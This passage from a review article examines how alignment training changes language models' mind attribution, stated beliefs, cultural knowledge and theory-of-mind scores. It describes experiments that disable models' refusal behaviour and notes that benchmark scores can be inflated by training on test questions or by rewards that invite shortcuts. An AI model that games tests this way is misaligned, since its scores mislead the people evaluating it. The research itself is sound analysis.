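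The researchers also looked for the change in the internal activity of Llama 3 8B by comparing the base and aligned models. They represented each contrast, such as refusing a harmful request versus complying with it, as a direction in that activity. In the base model, the direction for attributing minds to things was nearly unrelated to the direction for refusing. In the aligned model, the two pointed partly in opposite directions, as if calling a robot conscious had come to resemble complying with a harmful request. The direction that separated correct from incorrect inferences about characters in stories stayed unrelated to refusal. When the researchers replaced consciousness with a physical property such as durability, they found no significant shift, so the change was not a reaction to robots as a topic.

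This comparison uses a matched pair, but it covers only one model, and it tests all of post-training rather than safety tuning alone. It is also weaker evidence about theory of mind than it may seem, because a model could become much better or worse at inferring beliefs while that ability stayed unrelated to refusal. The evidence that the ability remains intact therefore comes mainly from the test scores.

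Kim and colleagues consider the suppression of mind attribution an unintended side effect. Nearly all the harmful requests they used to identify refusal concerned malicious uses such as cyberattacks, and almost none treated an AI as having feelings. But the researchers chose these requests themselves, so the requests are weak evidence about the developers' training data, which may well have included direct denials of consciousness.

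### Vampires, God and the afterlife

The follow-up extended the questions to broader beliefs and values. On 13 items about the supernatural, rated from 0 (definitely does not exist) to 3 (definitely does), the average rose from 1.20 with refusal to 1.63 without it. Ratings rose by about 0.7 each for witches and vampires, 0.5 for karma and 0.4 for communicating with the dead.

Kim and colleagues also asked the models 95 questions about religion, values, feelings, hope and freedom from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. Overall, disabling refusal moved the models' answers closer to the American distribution, and pushing the models to assert consciousness moved them closer still. Asked whether there is life after death, on a scale from −1 (no) to +1 (yes), Americans averaged +0.61 and the unaltered models −0.73. The models scored −0.07 with refusal disabled and +0.53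 when pushed to assert consciousness.

The results for belief in God are less consistent. In the March study, disabling refusal raised Gemma 2 2B's stated belief by 6 points out of 10 and left Gemma 2 9B's unchanged. In the follow-up, which used a different scale, the 2B model's belief did not change and the 9B model's rose slightly. Llama's belief rose in both studies. The average rise in March was 2.9 points when the models reasoned before answering and 0.4 when they did not.

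The altered models may simply have become more likely to agree. Ratings rose for robots, oceans, vampires and God, which is hard to explain if the models had recovered one coherent outlook. Ratings of humans barely rose, but they were already about 7 out of 10. Having the models rate a robot's durability with and without refusal would help to separate a change in beliefs about minds from a greater tendency to agree in general. The survey prompt may also have contributed, because it invited the models to choose a neutral option if they had reservations, and a cautious model would presumably choose that option more often.

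### Beliefs a model will not state

The 500 people who rated minds and the survey respondents all lived in the United States, so "more human" in these studies means closer to Americans. Beliefs about spirits, animals and God vary greatly between and within societies. A model that matched the American average would still be a poor guide to its users' beliefs in places where many people think that mountains or dead relatives have intentions.

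Kim and colleagues worry that suppressing such beliefs narrows the outlooks that models can represent. Suppose a woman takes food to her grandmother's grave. To predict that she will choose her grandmother's favourite dishes, a model may have to infer that she thinks her grandmother can enjoy them. If safety tuning has made such beliefs harder to represent, the model might treat the visit as purely symbolic and predict that any food would do. The theory-of-mind tests would not reveal this problem, because their questions are about other matters, such as who moved the grapes, who knows about the glass in a can of soup and who wanted to help a colleague.

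So far this is only a possibility, because the studies measured the models' own stated beliefs, not their predictions of what other people believe. A model that denies that the dead can enjoy anything may still predict which dishes a believer would choose for them, just as an atheist can predict what a churchgoer will do on Sunday. Researchers could test this by asking the same three models, with and without refusal, what believers in several societies would say and do. If the predictions stayed the same, safety tuning would have changed only the beliefs the models state as their own. If the predictions improved without refusal, safety tuning would have reduced the models' ability to model people from those societies.

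## What alignment does to knowledge of how cultures differ

To predict which dishes a believer would take to a grave, a model must know something about how believers think. Post-training might add to this knowledge, hide it behind a default answer or remove it. Research on people helps show what this knowledge consists of, because some parts of theory of mind develop similarly everywhere and others do not.

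In the United States and Australia, most children understand that two people can hold different opinions before they understand that someone who has never looked inside a box doesn't know what is in it. In China and Iran, most children learn them in the opposite order. Psychologists often explain this difference by whether parents talk more about what people think or about what people know. But in all four countries, children usually pass false-belief tests after both steps. A story like Sean's therefore tests an ability that develops very widely, although at somewhat different ages.

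Knowledge of conventions varies much more. Gohari Sadr and colleagues studied taarof, the Persian system of ritual courtesy. If a taxi driver in Iran says "Be my guest this time", the passenger should insist on paying. The researchers asked 33 people to respond to 30 scenes. Where custom called for taarof, native Persian speakers responded appropriately 81.8% of the time, heritage speakers 60.0% and non-Iranians 42.3%. Where custom called for directness, the groups were much closer, at 90.9%, 87.3% and 81.8%. In one scene, a host kept pressing chocolate on a guest who was full and had declined it. One non-Iranian took offence. That person could presumably attribute wishes to others, but didn't know that the host was being courteous.

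### Twelve countries and one line of models

The most detailed comparison of base and aligned models across societies tests knowledge of opinions rather than politeness. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, used 10,000 answers to the World Values Survey from people in twelve countries. For each answer, a model read a description of the respondent of about 60 words and predicted the answer. One respondent, for example, was a 68-year-old Australian Catholic who respects authority and generally trusts others.

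Ziaei then compared how much the predictions and the real answers varied within each country:

spread ratio = (standard deviation of predictions) / (standard deviation of people's answers)

A ratio of 1 means the predictions vary as much as people's answers do, and 0 means the model predicts the same answer for everyone. The table follows Llama 3.1 70B through the Tülu 3 post-training stages. "Western" covers Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the US, and "other" covers Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. The last column shows how far the predicted answers must move along the scale, on average, to match the real distribution.

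| Stage | Correct (%) | Spread, Western | Spread, other | Distance from real distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50.3 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| SFT | 51.2 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| DPO | 49.7 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 50.6 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

SFT halved the overall spread and created a gap between the two groups of countries. The later stages had little further effect. Accuracy hardly changed, so a study that reported only accuracy would have missed both effects of SFT.

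Noise also produces spread, so the base model's high ratios do not show that it had learned how Nigerians or Germans differ among themselves. On a question about whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, answered on a scale from 1 to 10, a model that picked numbers at random would have a standard deviation of 2.87. Given the spread of real answers, its ratio would be 0.97 in Kenya, 1.44 in Nigeria and 1.66 in Bangladesh. The base model did better than random guessing, which would be right at most a quarter of the time, and its distributions were closer to the real ones than those of any later stage. But it made larger errors on individuals than the SFT version did. None of the four versions predicted individuals as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer to each question, which would be right 52.6% of the time.

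The base model also received its questions as plain text, while the others received theirs in a chat format, which might account for part of the change. The tuned Qwen 3.5 9B showed almost no gap, but all the other post-trained models in the study showed one, including Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which Meta made from the same base model.

### Hidden or removed

Ziaei's main comparison recorded only each model's most probable answer, which may not show all that the model has learned. If 60% of the people who fit a description say "never justifiable" and the rest give a range of answers, a model that assigns exactly these probabilities would still have "never justifiable" as its recorded answer for each of them, with no spread.

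An experiment with GPT-4o supports this reading. When asked to predict individuals' answers, the model chose "never justifiable" for everyone, although Kenyans averaged 3.44. When Ziaei had it state a distribution of answers and then drew from it, the spread returned, but accuracy fell by 12 percentage points. GPT-4o could evidently represent some of the disagreement on this question, but asking for one answer per person hid it. The experiment does not show that alignment was responsible, because GPT-4o's base model is not public and so is unavailable for comparison.

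Training on the survey itself made the flattening worse. After further DPO on 15 other survey questions, the Tülu model predicted 57.9% of answers correctly, but its spread ratio fell to 0.33 outside the Western countries and to 0.11 in Nigeria. Ziaei explains part of this with a standard inequality:

Var( E[Y | X] ) ≤ Var(Y)

Here Y is a person's answer, X is the description, and E[Y | X] is the average answer among people who fit it. These averages vary less than individual answers, unless the description completely determines the answer. Ziaei estimates that a model that made the best possible use of the descriptions would have a ratio of about 0.31. The trained model's ratio was well above this for Western countries and below it for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, so the brevity of the descriptions cannot explain why some countries lost so much more than others.

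Other research also suggests that alignment flattens cultural differences, but the direction of change varies between models. *PLURAL* (2026) used DPO to train a separate version of a model for each country. The versions moved towards the values of their countries but ended up more alike than the countries are. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), which uses survey data from 14 countries, also describes a trade-off between matching a culture and preserving diversity. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models on cases where a cultural norm conflicts with what a person prefers. Tuning made Llama more likely to side with the person, and Qwen slightly more likely, but it made DeepSeek and Mistral models follow the norm more. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that alignment always imposes the same individualist outlook.

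*From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) reports that training on the World Values Survey improved the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on other cultural tasks but made the instruction-tuned version worse. Both versions gave fewer invalid answers afterwards, so the base model may have improved more by learning to follow instructions than by learning about cultures.

### Whose opinions and whose English

An earlier study, *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024), had already linked alignment to American opinion. It compared the answers of nine models built on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B with survey answers from seven countries. Before alignment, Llama 2's answers were closer to American than to Jordanian opinion by 0.3 percentage points, and afterwards by 4.5. For China, the gap grew from 1.4 points to 3.1. Llama 2 was closer to Nigerian than to American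 opinion by 2.5 points before alignment, but closer to American opinion by 3.5 afterwards. Agreement with Germany and Australia, relative to the US, did not change significantly.

These were the models' own answers rather than predictions about Jordanians or Nigerians, so the shift shows a changed default rather than lost knowledge.

Ryan and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to mind-reading. They gave models transcripts of a game in which one player hints at a secret word and the other guesses it, and asked the models to name the word. The base version of Mistral 7B got about 8% right whether the players were American, Indian or Nigerian. SFT raised this by 29 points for American speakers, 20 for Nigerian speakers and 15 for Indian speakers. Some of the gain must come from the model learning to give a usable answer at all, but that alone would not favour American speakers. The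 test is only limited evidence about social reasoning across cultures, because a secret word is neither a belief nor a feeling, and dialect is only part of culture.

Alignment also improved Tülu 2's reading comprehension in all nine languages tested. About 13% of the examples used to tune it were not in English, apparently by accident.

A language model does not always pick up the bias of the reward model used to train it. The reward model for Starling 7B, one of the models in the study, ranked countries much as Americans did in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93. Yet Starling itself ranked countries much like the other models built on Mistral. Ryan and colleagues conclude that a reward has little influence on topics missing from the training prompts.

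The content of the training data matters in the same way during SFT. Bhatia and colleagues, who found that SFT sets most of a model's stances, trained one small Llama 3 model on two general-purpose datasets, neither designed to teach opinions about immigration. WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the share of neutral responses on immigration by 38 points. Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, barely changed the neutral share but raised the share of supportive responses by 15 points. DPO could also shift stances substantially when the researchers built preference pairs whose answers took opposite sides. Preference training may therefore leave cultural knowledge unchanged mainly because the two answers in an ordinary preference pair seldom differ on it.

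### White lanterns and a moved onion

*Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces CEDAR, a test that requires a model to infer a feeling from a scene, which opinion surveys do not. It has 10,962 items in seven languages, and about a quarter of them include a picture. One item presents a scene hung with white lanterns, which East Asian observers tend to associate with funerals and mourning, while others may find the scene tranquil or even festive. The model has to choose among 14 emotions, and the correct answer is the one that most native speakers of the language chose. The researchers removed phrases that name emotions, so most items are implicit in the strict sense.

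All 17 models tested were already tuned. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged about 47% on the text items and 41% on those with pictures, compared with 7% for guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 61.8% of the English text items right but only 29.6% of the Japanese ones. GPT-4o's scores were closer together, at 53.7% in English and 43.0% in Japanese.

Scores below 50% on CEDAR sound worse than they are. The researchers selected scenes on which models had predicted different emotions for different languages, so the easy cases are left out. People who share a language can also disagree about how a scene feels, so even a native speaker would sometimes miss the majority answer. CEDAR also uses language as a rough stand-in for culture, so Spanish speakers in Madrid and Lima share one answer key.

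Models tended to choose intense emotions over quiet ones, but on the text items GPT-4o leaned towards pleasant intense emotions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards unpleasant ones. The errors therefore do not fit a general positivity heuristic, and any bias that alignment introduced was not the same in all the models.

*XToM* (Chan, Yim and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether models reason about beliefs equally well in English, Chinese, German, French and Japanese. A typical item is a false-belief story in which someone moves an onion from a bottle to the pantry while another person is out of the room. On the conversation-based part of the test, DeepSeek-R1 scored 75.5% in English and 84.3% in Chinese, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 58.8% in English and 42.1% in Japanese. Models answered factual questions about the same conversations much more accurately and consistently, so they had generally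 understood the text.

This is good evidence that belief tracking in these models depends on the language of the story. We can learn little from it about culture, because the stories are translations with the same content.

Chan and colleagues also report that training in one language helps in others. Training on English items raised the tuned Llama 3.1 8B from 30.8% to 48.7% in Chinese. But if these questions have two options, as the onion question does, the model only rose from below chance to about chance. Nearly all their trained models scored between 35% and 55%, as would be expected if they had learned little more than to give a valid answer.

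No study seems to combine cultural variation, unstated mental states and a comparison with a matched base model. CEDAR has the first two, as does CulturalToM-VQA to some extent, but neither includes base models. Ziaei and Ryan included base models but mostly studied opinions. Ryan's secret-word game comes closest to all three. Running CEDAR's text items on a base model and its aligned versions would fill much of this gap. Every answer is one of 14 emotion words, so researchers could score the models by comparing the probabilities they assign to those words.

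### Lessons in courtesy

If developers can teach a model the conventions of a culture, it matters less whether alignment hid or removed them. In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) borrowed from anthropology the idea that people acquire a culture by imitating others and working out what they intend. They had Llama 3.1 70B play both sides of everyday conversations in different settings, moving a scene from a bar in London to a teahouse in Suzhou, for example. They then used a model to label the intention behind each turn, and trained smaller models on the conversations and labels.

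The researchers tested the models on World Values Survey questions from five countries. The tuned Llama 3.1 8B predicted 31.6% of individual answers correctly before training on conversations and intentions together, and 39.7% after it. Training on conversations alone gave 34.5%, and training on intentions alone gave 31.2%, no better than the score before training. Training on intentions therefore helped only when combined with training on conversations. Training on mathematics problems gave about 33%, so further training in general does not explain the gain. Llama's gain was the largest in the study. Mistral 7B barely improved, and the predicted distributions of Qwen2.5 7B became slightly worse.

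The smaller models learned from Llama's portrayals of Chinese or Mexican people rather than from the people themselves. One intention label describes a speaker as humble and respectful, "as is expected in Chinese culture" towards someone older or of higher status. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such data may contain caricatures. Their approach also assumes that the large aligned model already has the cultural knowledge, which fits better with alignment hiding that knowledge than with alignment removing it.

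The experiments on taarof give clearer results because custom determines the right response. Gohari Sadr and colleagues wrote 450 scenes, 70% of which call for taarof and the rest for directness. They trained the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B on 345 of them, using both appropriate and inappropriate responses, and tested it on the other 105. The table's last column is calculated like the score for the false-belief stories, so anyone who is equally courteous in both kinds of scene scores roughly 0.

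| | Taarof expected (%) | Directness expected (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 37.2 | 63.0 | 0.00 |
| After SFT | 59.0 | 77.8 | 0.37 |
| After DPO | 79.5 | 70.4 | 0.50 |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3 | 81.8 | 0.24 |
| Native speakers | 81.8 | 90.9 | 0.73 |

The scores are approximate because the human participants answered a different set of scenes and, judging from the percentages, only 27 of the test scenes called for directness. Across all 450 scenes, the untrained model would score about 0.27, close to the non-Iranians. Even so, the trained models improved where taarof was expected without getting worse where it wasn't, so they did not simply become more ceremonious.

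DPO helped more than SFT here, probably because the preferred responses followed the custom and the rejected ones broke it. Ordinary preference data lacks this contrast.

Much of the knowledge was already in the model. With twelve worked examples in the prompt and no training, Llama scored 57.6% on the scenes that call for taarof, nearly as high as after SFT. Translating the scenes into Persian raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 36.6% to 68.6%, which matches the earlier finding that a local word or phrase can bring out local knowledge. On CEDAR's Japanese picture items, though, Gemma 3 27B did worse with Japanese instructions (30.5%) than with English ones (44.1%).

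Whether such lessons carry over to other cultures is unknown. Gohari Sadr and colleagues leave this to future research, and Liu and colleagues' main results cover only cultures for which they had generated conversations. Their gains did carry over from English to those cultures' local languages, but that is a smaller step. The taarof scenes draw on 30 types of courtesy, which can appear in both training and test. A model could therefore do well by learning to decline an offer at first, without inferring whether the person making it means it. Such a model might correctly decline tea in Isfahan but also decline it in Oslo, where the host would take the refusal as final.

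### Adapting to a person or to a label

A model that adapts to the culture it infers for a user can serve that user better, but it can also treat the user as a typical member of a group. The dumpling guest shows how much this matters. With the invented numbers used earlier, a guest who has refused twice wants more food with a probability of about 5% if plain speaking is the custom, and 47% if courtesy demands refusal. Now suppose the guest grew up in Toronto with Chinese parents and is equally likely to follow either custom. The probability becomes:

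(0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1.90) = 0.475 / 1.425 ≈ 33%

The fraction is the share of guests who want more among those who refuse twice. A host who labels the guest "Canadian" will clear the table too readily, and one who labels the guest "Chinese" will be too sure that the refusals mean little.

Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Box Me In*, two of whom also led the work on CEDAR, try to build this kind of uncertainty into a model's instructions. Their method, DyCAC, involves no training. It describes each country by six numbers, such as how individualist it is, and weights several countries at once by how well they fit what a person has said so far:

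q_i = (π_i × ℓ_i) / Σ_j (π_j × ℓ_j)

Here π_i is the prior probability that the speaker comes from culture i, ℓ_i is how well the latest remark fits that culture, and q_i is the resulting weight. The method averages the country profiles using these weights, blends in the style of the conversation, and updates the result at every turn.

On CEDAR's text items, DyCAC raised the score of Gemma 3 12B from 31.4% to 41.9%. A version that used only the single best-fitting country reached 41.2%, so mixing countries added 0.7 points on text, compared with 2.6 points on the items with pictures. For Qwen 3.5 35B, the mixture added about one point on text and half a point with pictures. CEDAR is a poor test of the mixture, because its items have no continuing conversation to learn from. Its answer key also contains only the majority response for each language, so a method that accurately stereotyped everyone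 would get a perfect score.

Even a flexible method like DyCAC can rely on crude cultural profiles. In the researchers' example, a speaker facing a prisoner's dilemma points out that one of the players could go free. DyCAC then gives more weight to individualist profiles, such as that of the United States. But people in any culture would notice that possibility, so the remark is much better evidence about the speaker's situation than about their nationality.

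The taarof study contains plainer cases of stereotyping. In one scenario, a woman in Iran offers a co-worker some of her lunch, and GPT-4o, playing the co-worker, declines because accepting would not be appropriate "given our genders". Taarof requires a guest of any gender to decline at first, so the response was correct but the stated reason was wrong. A test that scored only behaviour would count this refusal as cultural competence. GPT-4o also followed the custom more often with women (43.6%) than with men (30.9%).

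A model that treats everyone alike still applies somebody's conventions, and in Ryan's models alignment had moved the default towards American opinion. Gohari Sadr and colleagues recommend letting users control how a system adapts to them instead of having it guess from their background. That works for users themselves, but they cannot set the preferences of other people they ask about. If a host asks whether a guest is still hungry, the model has to infer what the guest wants from what the guest says and does, with the guest's background as one uncertain clue.

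## What would show that a model represents minds

A model may conclude that a guest who has refused dumplings twice is still hungry by inferring what she wants, what courtesy demands, and how the two together lead her to refuse. Or it may be repeating a pattern from the many guides to Chinese etiquette in its training data, in which such a guest turns out to be hungry. On the fourth view of alignment, present tests cannot distinguish between these explanations. If so, the claim that post-training improves only the surface and the claim that it brings out real inference both go beyond the evidence.

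### The same answer by another route

Hu and colleagues distinguish matching people's answers from matching their computations, and want tests to target the computations. A stronger requirement is that the computation be theory-like, meaning that it contains a model of how mental states cause actions and runs that model backwards to infer mental states from actions. Psychologists disagree about whether people do this. People might instead imagine making the decision themselves, or link visible features directly to mental states.

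An animal or child passes the mirror test if it sees a dot on its forehead in a mirror and reaches for its own head. To show how such a test can mislead, Hu and colleagues imagine a robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever it sees a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test may still be a good one for children.

Language models can also be right for the wrong reasons. If Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually there. Developers of closed models can also train them on published test questions the models failed, which Hu and colleagues call "training away". They compare this to adding each missed product to a multiplication table, which raises the score without teaching multiplication.

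Researchers often try to expose such shortcuts by altering familiar stories, but models can also fail the altered versions for reasons unrelated to whether they represent minds. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When researchers made the bag transparent, several models still predicted that Sam would believe the label. People also did worse on changes like this, though not as badly as the models. A model might fail because it reasons poorly about transparent plastic, which would be little evidence about its grasp of minds. Extra sentences can also mislead. If the writer mentions that Sam cannot taste what is in the bag, a reader may wonder why and give the label more weight.

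### Apples, oranges and a film festival

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, proposed three criteria for a theory of mind that a model could meet without thinking as people do, even if its ideas about people were strange. The theory should be coherent, combining beliefs, desires and costs systematically to predict actions. It should be abstract, working the same way in different settings. It should also be consistent, so that the mental states it infers from an action would lead it to predict that action.

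In the first setting, Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. He has beliefs about whether each contains apples, oranges or both, and he likes one or both fruits. The researchers gave GPT-4o every combination of these beliefs and preferences and recorded the probabilities it assigned to "box" and "basket" as Jason's choice. Its predictions agreed better with a rule-based model of human reasoning when that model used beliefs, desires and effort than when it left some of these out.

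The test was easy, though. The walk is worthwhile in only four of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires, when Jason expects nothing he likes in the box and something he likes in the basket. A model that always predicted "box" would therefore be right 85% of the time. GPT-4o did better, since it sometimes correctly predicted that he would cross the room.

The second study moved the problem to a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and the character has beliefs about whether each is an action film, a romance or both. Each question about fruit has a counterpart about films, so a model that applied the same principles to both should give matching answers. The correlations between GPT-4o's answers in the two settings were:

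| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The action | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| Beliefs | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| Desires | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

Only the inferences about beliefs carried over well. But a sensible person might expect different numbers of people to put up with waiting an extra 85 minutes and with walking 50 steps. Muchovej and colleagues expected correlations near 1 and compared GPT-4o with rules rather than with people's answers to the same questions. If people's answers correlated at 0.7, say, GPT-4o's 0.48 for actions would look better, though its 0.18 for desires would still be poor.

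The third study, whose result is the most important of the three, tested consistency. As an invented example, suppose Jason thinks that the box contains apples and the basket contains oranges. A model predicts that he will walk to the basket with probability 90% if he likes only oranges, 10% if he likes both fruits and 2% if he likes only apples. If the three preferences were equally likely beforehand and Jason walks to the basket, these predictions imply that he likes only oranges with probability 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10 + 0.02), or about 88%. If the model answers 40% when asked directly, it contradicts itself. Muchovej and colleagues made this kind of comparison throughout both settings, and GPT-4o's direct answers did not fit its predictions.

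Muchovej and colleagues also tried a less strict check, because a model might not reason in this Bayesian way or might start from different assumptions about people's tastes. They fed each mental state that GPT-4o had inferred back into the prediction task, and GPT-4o often failed to predict the action it had just explained. They conclude that its predictions and inferences are unrelated, but their results show only that agreement fell short of the near-perfect level they had required.

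Muchovej and colleagues tested one aligned model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They expect similar results from other models but did not test any. Without GPT-4o's base model to compare it with, nobody can say whether or how alignment changed the consistency of its answers.

### Shared parts

Results from inside models are more favourable. If a model represents minds generally, it should use the same internal parts for different social tasks. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, looked for parts that serve both theory of mind and understanding implied meaning. Across 48 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, accuracy on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.68. A model's theory-of-mind score also predicted its score on implied meaning better than its general language ability did. Fine-tuned models did slightly better than base models across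 both kinds of task.

A generally capable model would do well on both anyway, so the researchers adapted a method from brain imaging. In one of their stories, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia then moves them to a drawer. In the control story, a transit agency changes a bus time while the old printed schedules still circulate. Both stories involve outdated information, but only in the first is it a person's belief. In 20 models, the researchers found the units that responded most differently to the two kinds of story, at most 1% of the total, and set them to zero.

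Switching off the theory-of-mind units lowered accuracy on both theory of mind and implied meaning, as it should if the tasks share these units. But to isolate the effect of these units, one has to subtract the damage done by switching off units nearly at random. For this comparison, the researchers switched off the same number of the units that had responded least. On their statistical scale, the loss from switching off the theory-of-mind units was 0.25 for theory of mind and 0.30 for implied meaning, only 0.06 and 0.07 more than the loss from switching off the least responsive units. If these estimates are on the same scale, about three quarters of the loss was not specific to the theory-of-mind units.

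The predicted contrast with ordinary language tasks was also unclear. Switching off the units did not reliably harm performance on those tasks, but the harm to understanding implied meaning was not reliably greater. Units picked out by stories about irony and deceit, which should have mattered for implied meaning, had no special effect. Switching off the belief-related units hurt models about as much on entity tracking, which is keeping track of where things are as a text describes changes. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, which seems right.

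Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks. They used pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. In one social pair, a colleague either takes credit for someone's work or helps with a flat tyre, and the model has to infer anger or gratitude. For each task, they estimated which 0.1% of neurons mattered most. They then replaced those neurons' activity with their activity on the other problem in the pair, and tested the model on a different task:

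| Neurons important for | Loss on other tasks of the same kind (points) | Loss on tasks of other kinds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Social tasks depend on shared neurons that matter less for mathematics or physics. GPT-2, an old and weak model, represents the difference between social and physical words but did not show this separation between tasks, so shared vocabulary is unlikely to explain it. Of the four groups of tasks, the social ones had the least in common with each other, so models may handle them with several loosely connected skills.

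Both studies are evidence against the idea that models use a separate trick for each social test. But finding that different tests rely on the same part of a model does not show what that part does. A part that tracks who was in the room could help with false beliefs, hints and the location of the keys without representing anybody's belief. Neither study establishes whether alignment creates or strengthens this sharing. Tsvilodub and colleagues included base and fine-tuned models, but they mainly compared the damage across model sizes and types of story.

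### What training on the test teaches

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, approached the question from the other end, by training small models to pass. They started from instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models and used 3,200 questions, mostly about several people who enter and leave a room while someone moves an object. Reinforcement learning rewarded a model for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. Other copies went through supervised fine-tuning on the answers alone. The questions in training went up to what one person thinks a second thinks a third thinks. The hardest test questions added a fourth person (percentages correct):

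| Model | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 23.8 | 85.8 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 25.2 | 89.3 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27.5 | 88.2 | 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.8 | 82.8 | 94.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, long-context version | 17.8 | 94.5 | 93.7 |

On questions that most people would find very hard, GPT-4o scored 46.2%, and a model with half a billion parameters scored nearly twice that after a short course of training. The small model is still very unlikely to understand people better than GPT-4o does.

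The models' written reasoning supports this doubt. On a related test that included easier questions, the 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 41% to 79% as its responses became 88% shorter. The smallest models often just repeated the answer. The long-context 7B model kept tracking who had seen what. Reading its reasoning, with the concluding sentence removed, raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 30.5% to 77.3%, while reading the 3B model's reasoning raised it only to 55.8%.

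Lu and colleagues take all this as evidence that a model can solve such tests without simulating minds step by step. In one of the paper's examples, five people are in a playroom with a tangerine, and the question is where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks it is. The answer is where the tangerine was when Chloe left, because she is the first of the four to leave for good. Someone who knew the rule "find the first of these people to leave for good, and see where the object was then" could answer without nesting any beliefs, and a fourth person would be as easy to add as a third. It is unknown whether the models learned this rule, but it would explain why they did so well on questions longer than those in their training.

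Short answers are weaker evidence than they seem, however, because a model can track beliefs without writing anything down, as it would have to when researchers score only the next word of a false-belief story. The training also taught something that transferred. The 0.5B model's accuracy on ToMi, a false-belief test it had not trained on, rose from 29% to 54% with reinforcement learning and to 78% with SFT. But SFT also reduced the models' scores on a mathematics test almost to zero, so whatever it taught them was narrow.

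If rewarding only the answer invites shortcuts, developers could reward the reasoning as well. Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) did this with two Qwen3 models in *Social-R1*. They wrote ToMBench-Hard, a set of 800 questions designed to defeat shortcuts. Human experts got nearly 90% of them right, while leading models such as GPT-5 and o3 did far worse. An example from the older ToMBench shows the kind of mistake the training was meant to prevent. A robot has lived underground and has never seen the sky or a human. It spins slowly with its arms out, and the model must say what it might be imitating. Before this training, the 8B model answered "a dancer", which the robot cannot have seen.

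The reward for each response combined several scores:

R = R_format × [ w₀ × R_answer + τ × ( w₁ × R_structure + w₂ × R_content ) ] × R_length

R_answer is for a correct answer. R_structure is for reasoning that goes from the social cues to their interpretation, then to people's goals and only then to a response. R_content is for staying faithful to the story at each of these steps. R_format and R_length multiply the rest, so a model cannot earn much with good reasoning that is badly formatted, repetitive or far too long. The weights w₁ and w₂ grow during training, and τ scales the two reasoning scores. These are the results for the 8B model (percentages correct):

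| Training | ToMBench-Hard | SimpleToM | Hi-ToM | White lies | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8 | 61.8 | 55.0 | 46.6 | 58.8 |
| Reward for format and answers | 50.4 | 94.3 | 62.3 | 48.6 | 70.0 |
| Full reward | 62.8 | 96.8 | 70.8 | 50.8 | 72.7 |

Most of the average gain came from rewarding answers. The full reward helped most on ToMBench-Hard and HiToM, though ToMBench-Hard had only 100 test questions, so its 12-point difference is uncertain. The most surprising result in the table is that training on 700 other questions nearly eliminated errors on SimpleToM, a test that had shown a large gap between inferring what people know and using that inference. Perhaps the models already had the ability and needed only practice in applying it. But every main character in SimpleToM is unaware of something, and a model trained on hard questions about things people haven't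 seen might just learn to expect ignorance.

Wu and colleagues also claim that the full reward made the reasoning more genuine. Models trained only on answers tended to discuss the multiple-choice options from the start, as if choosing first and finding reasons afterwards. With the full reward, the 8B model hardly mentioned the options until the end. But the structure reward was designed to discourage early references to the options, so this shows only that the model learned to write differently, and it may still choose an answer first. In a human audit of 80 responses, the content reward improved the interpretation of social cues from 71.3% to 77.5% correct, a difference of about five responses.

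Rewarding the reasoning has the same problem as having raters reward warm replies, because the judge sees only the text. Here, GPT-4o judged the structure of the reasoning, and a model trained on o3's preferences judged its content. Both sets of experiments show that researchers can raise theory-of-mind scores quickly and in very different ways, so a score is weak evidence of deep social reasoning unless one also knows how the model was trained. Ordinary alignment training does not usually target theory-of-mind questions this directly, but it is hard to rule out such training when a developer keeps its data secret.

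### Newer models, ability by ability

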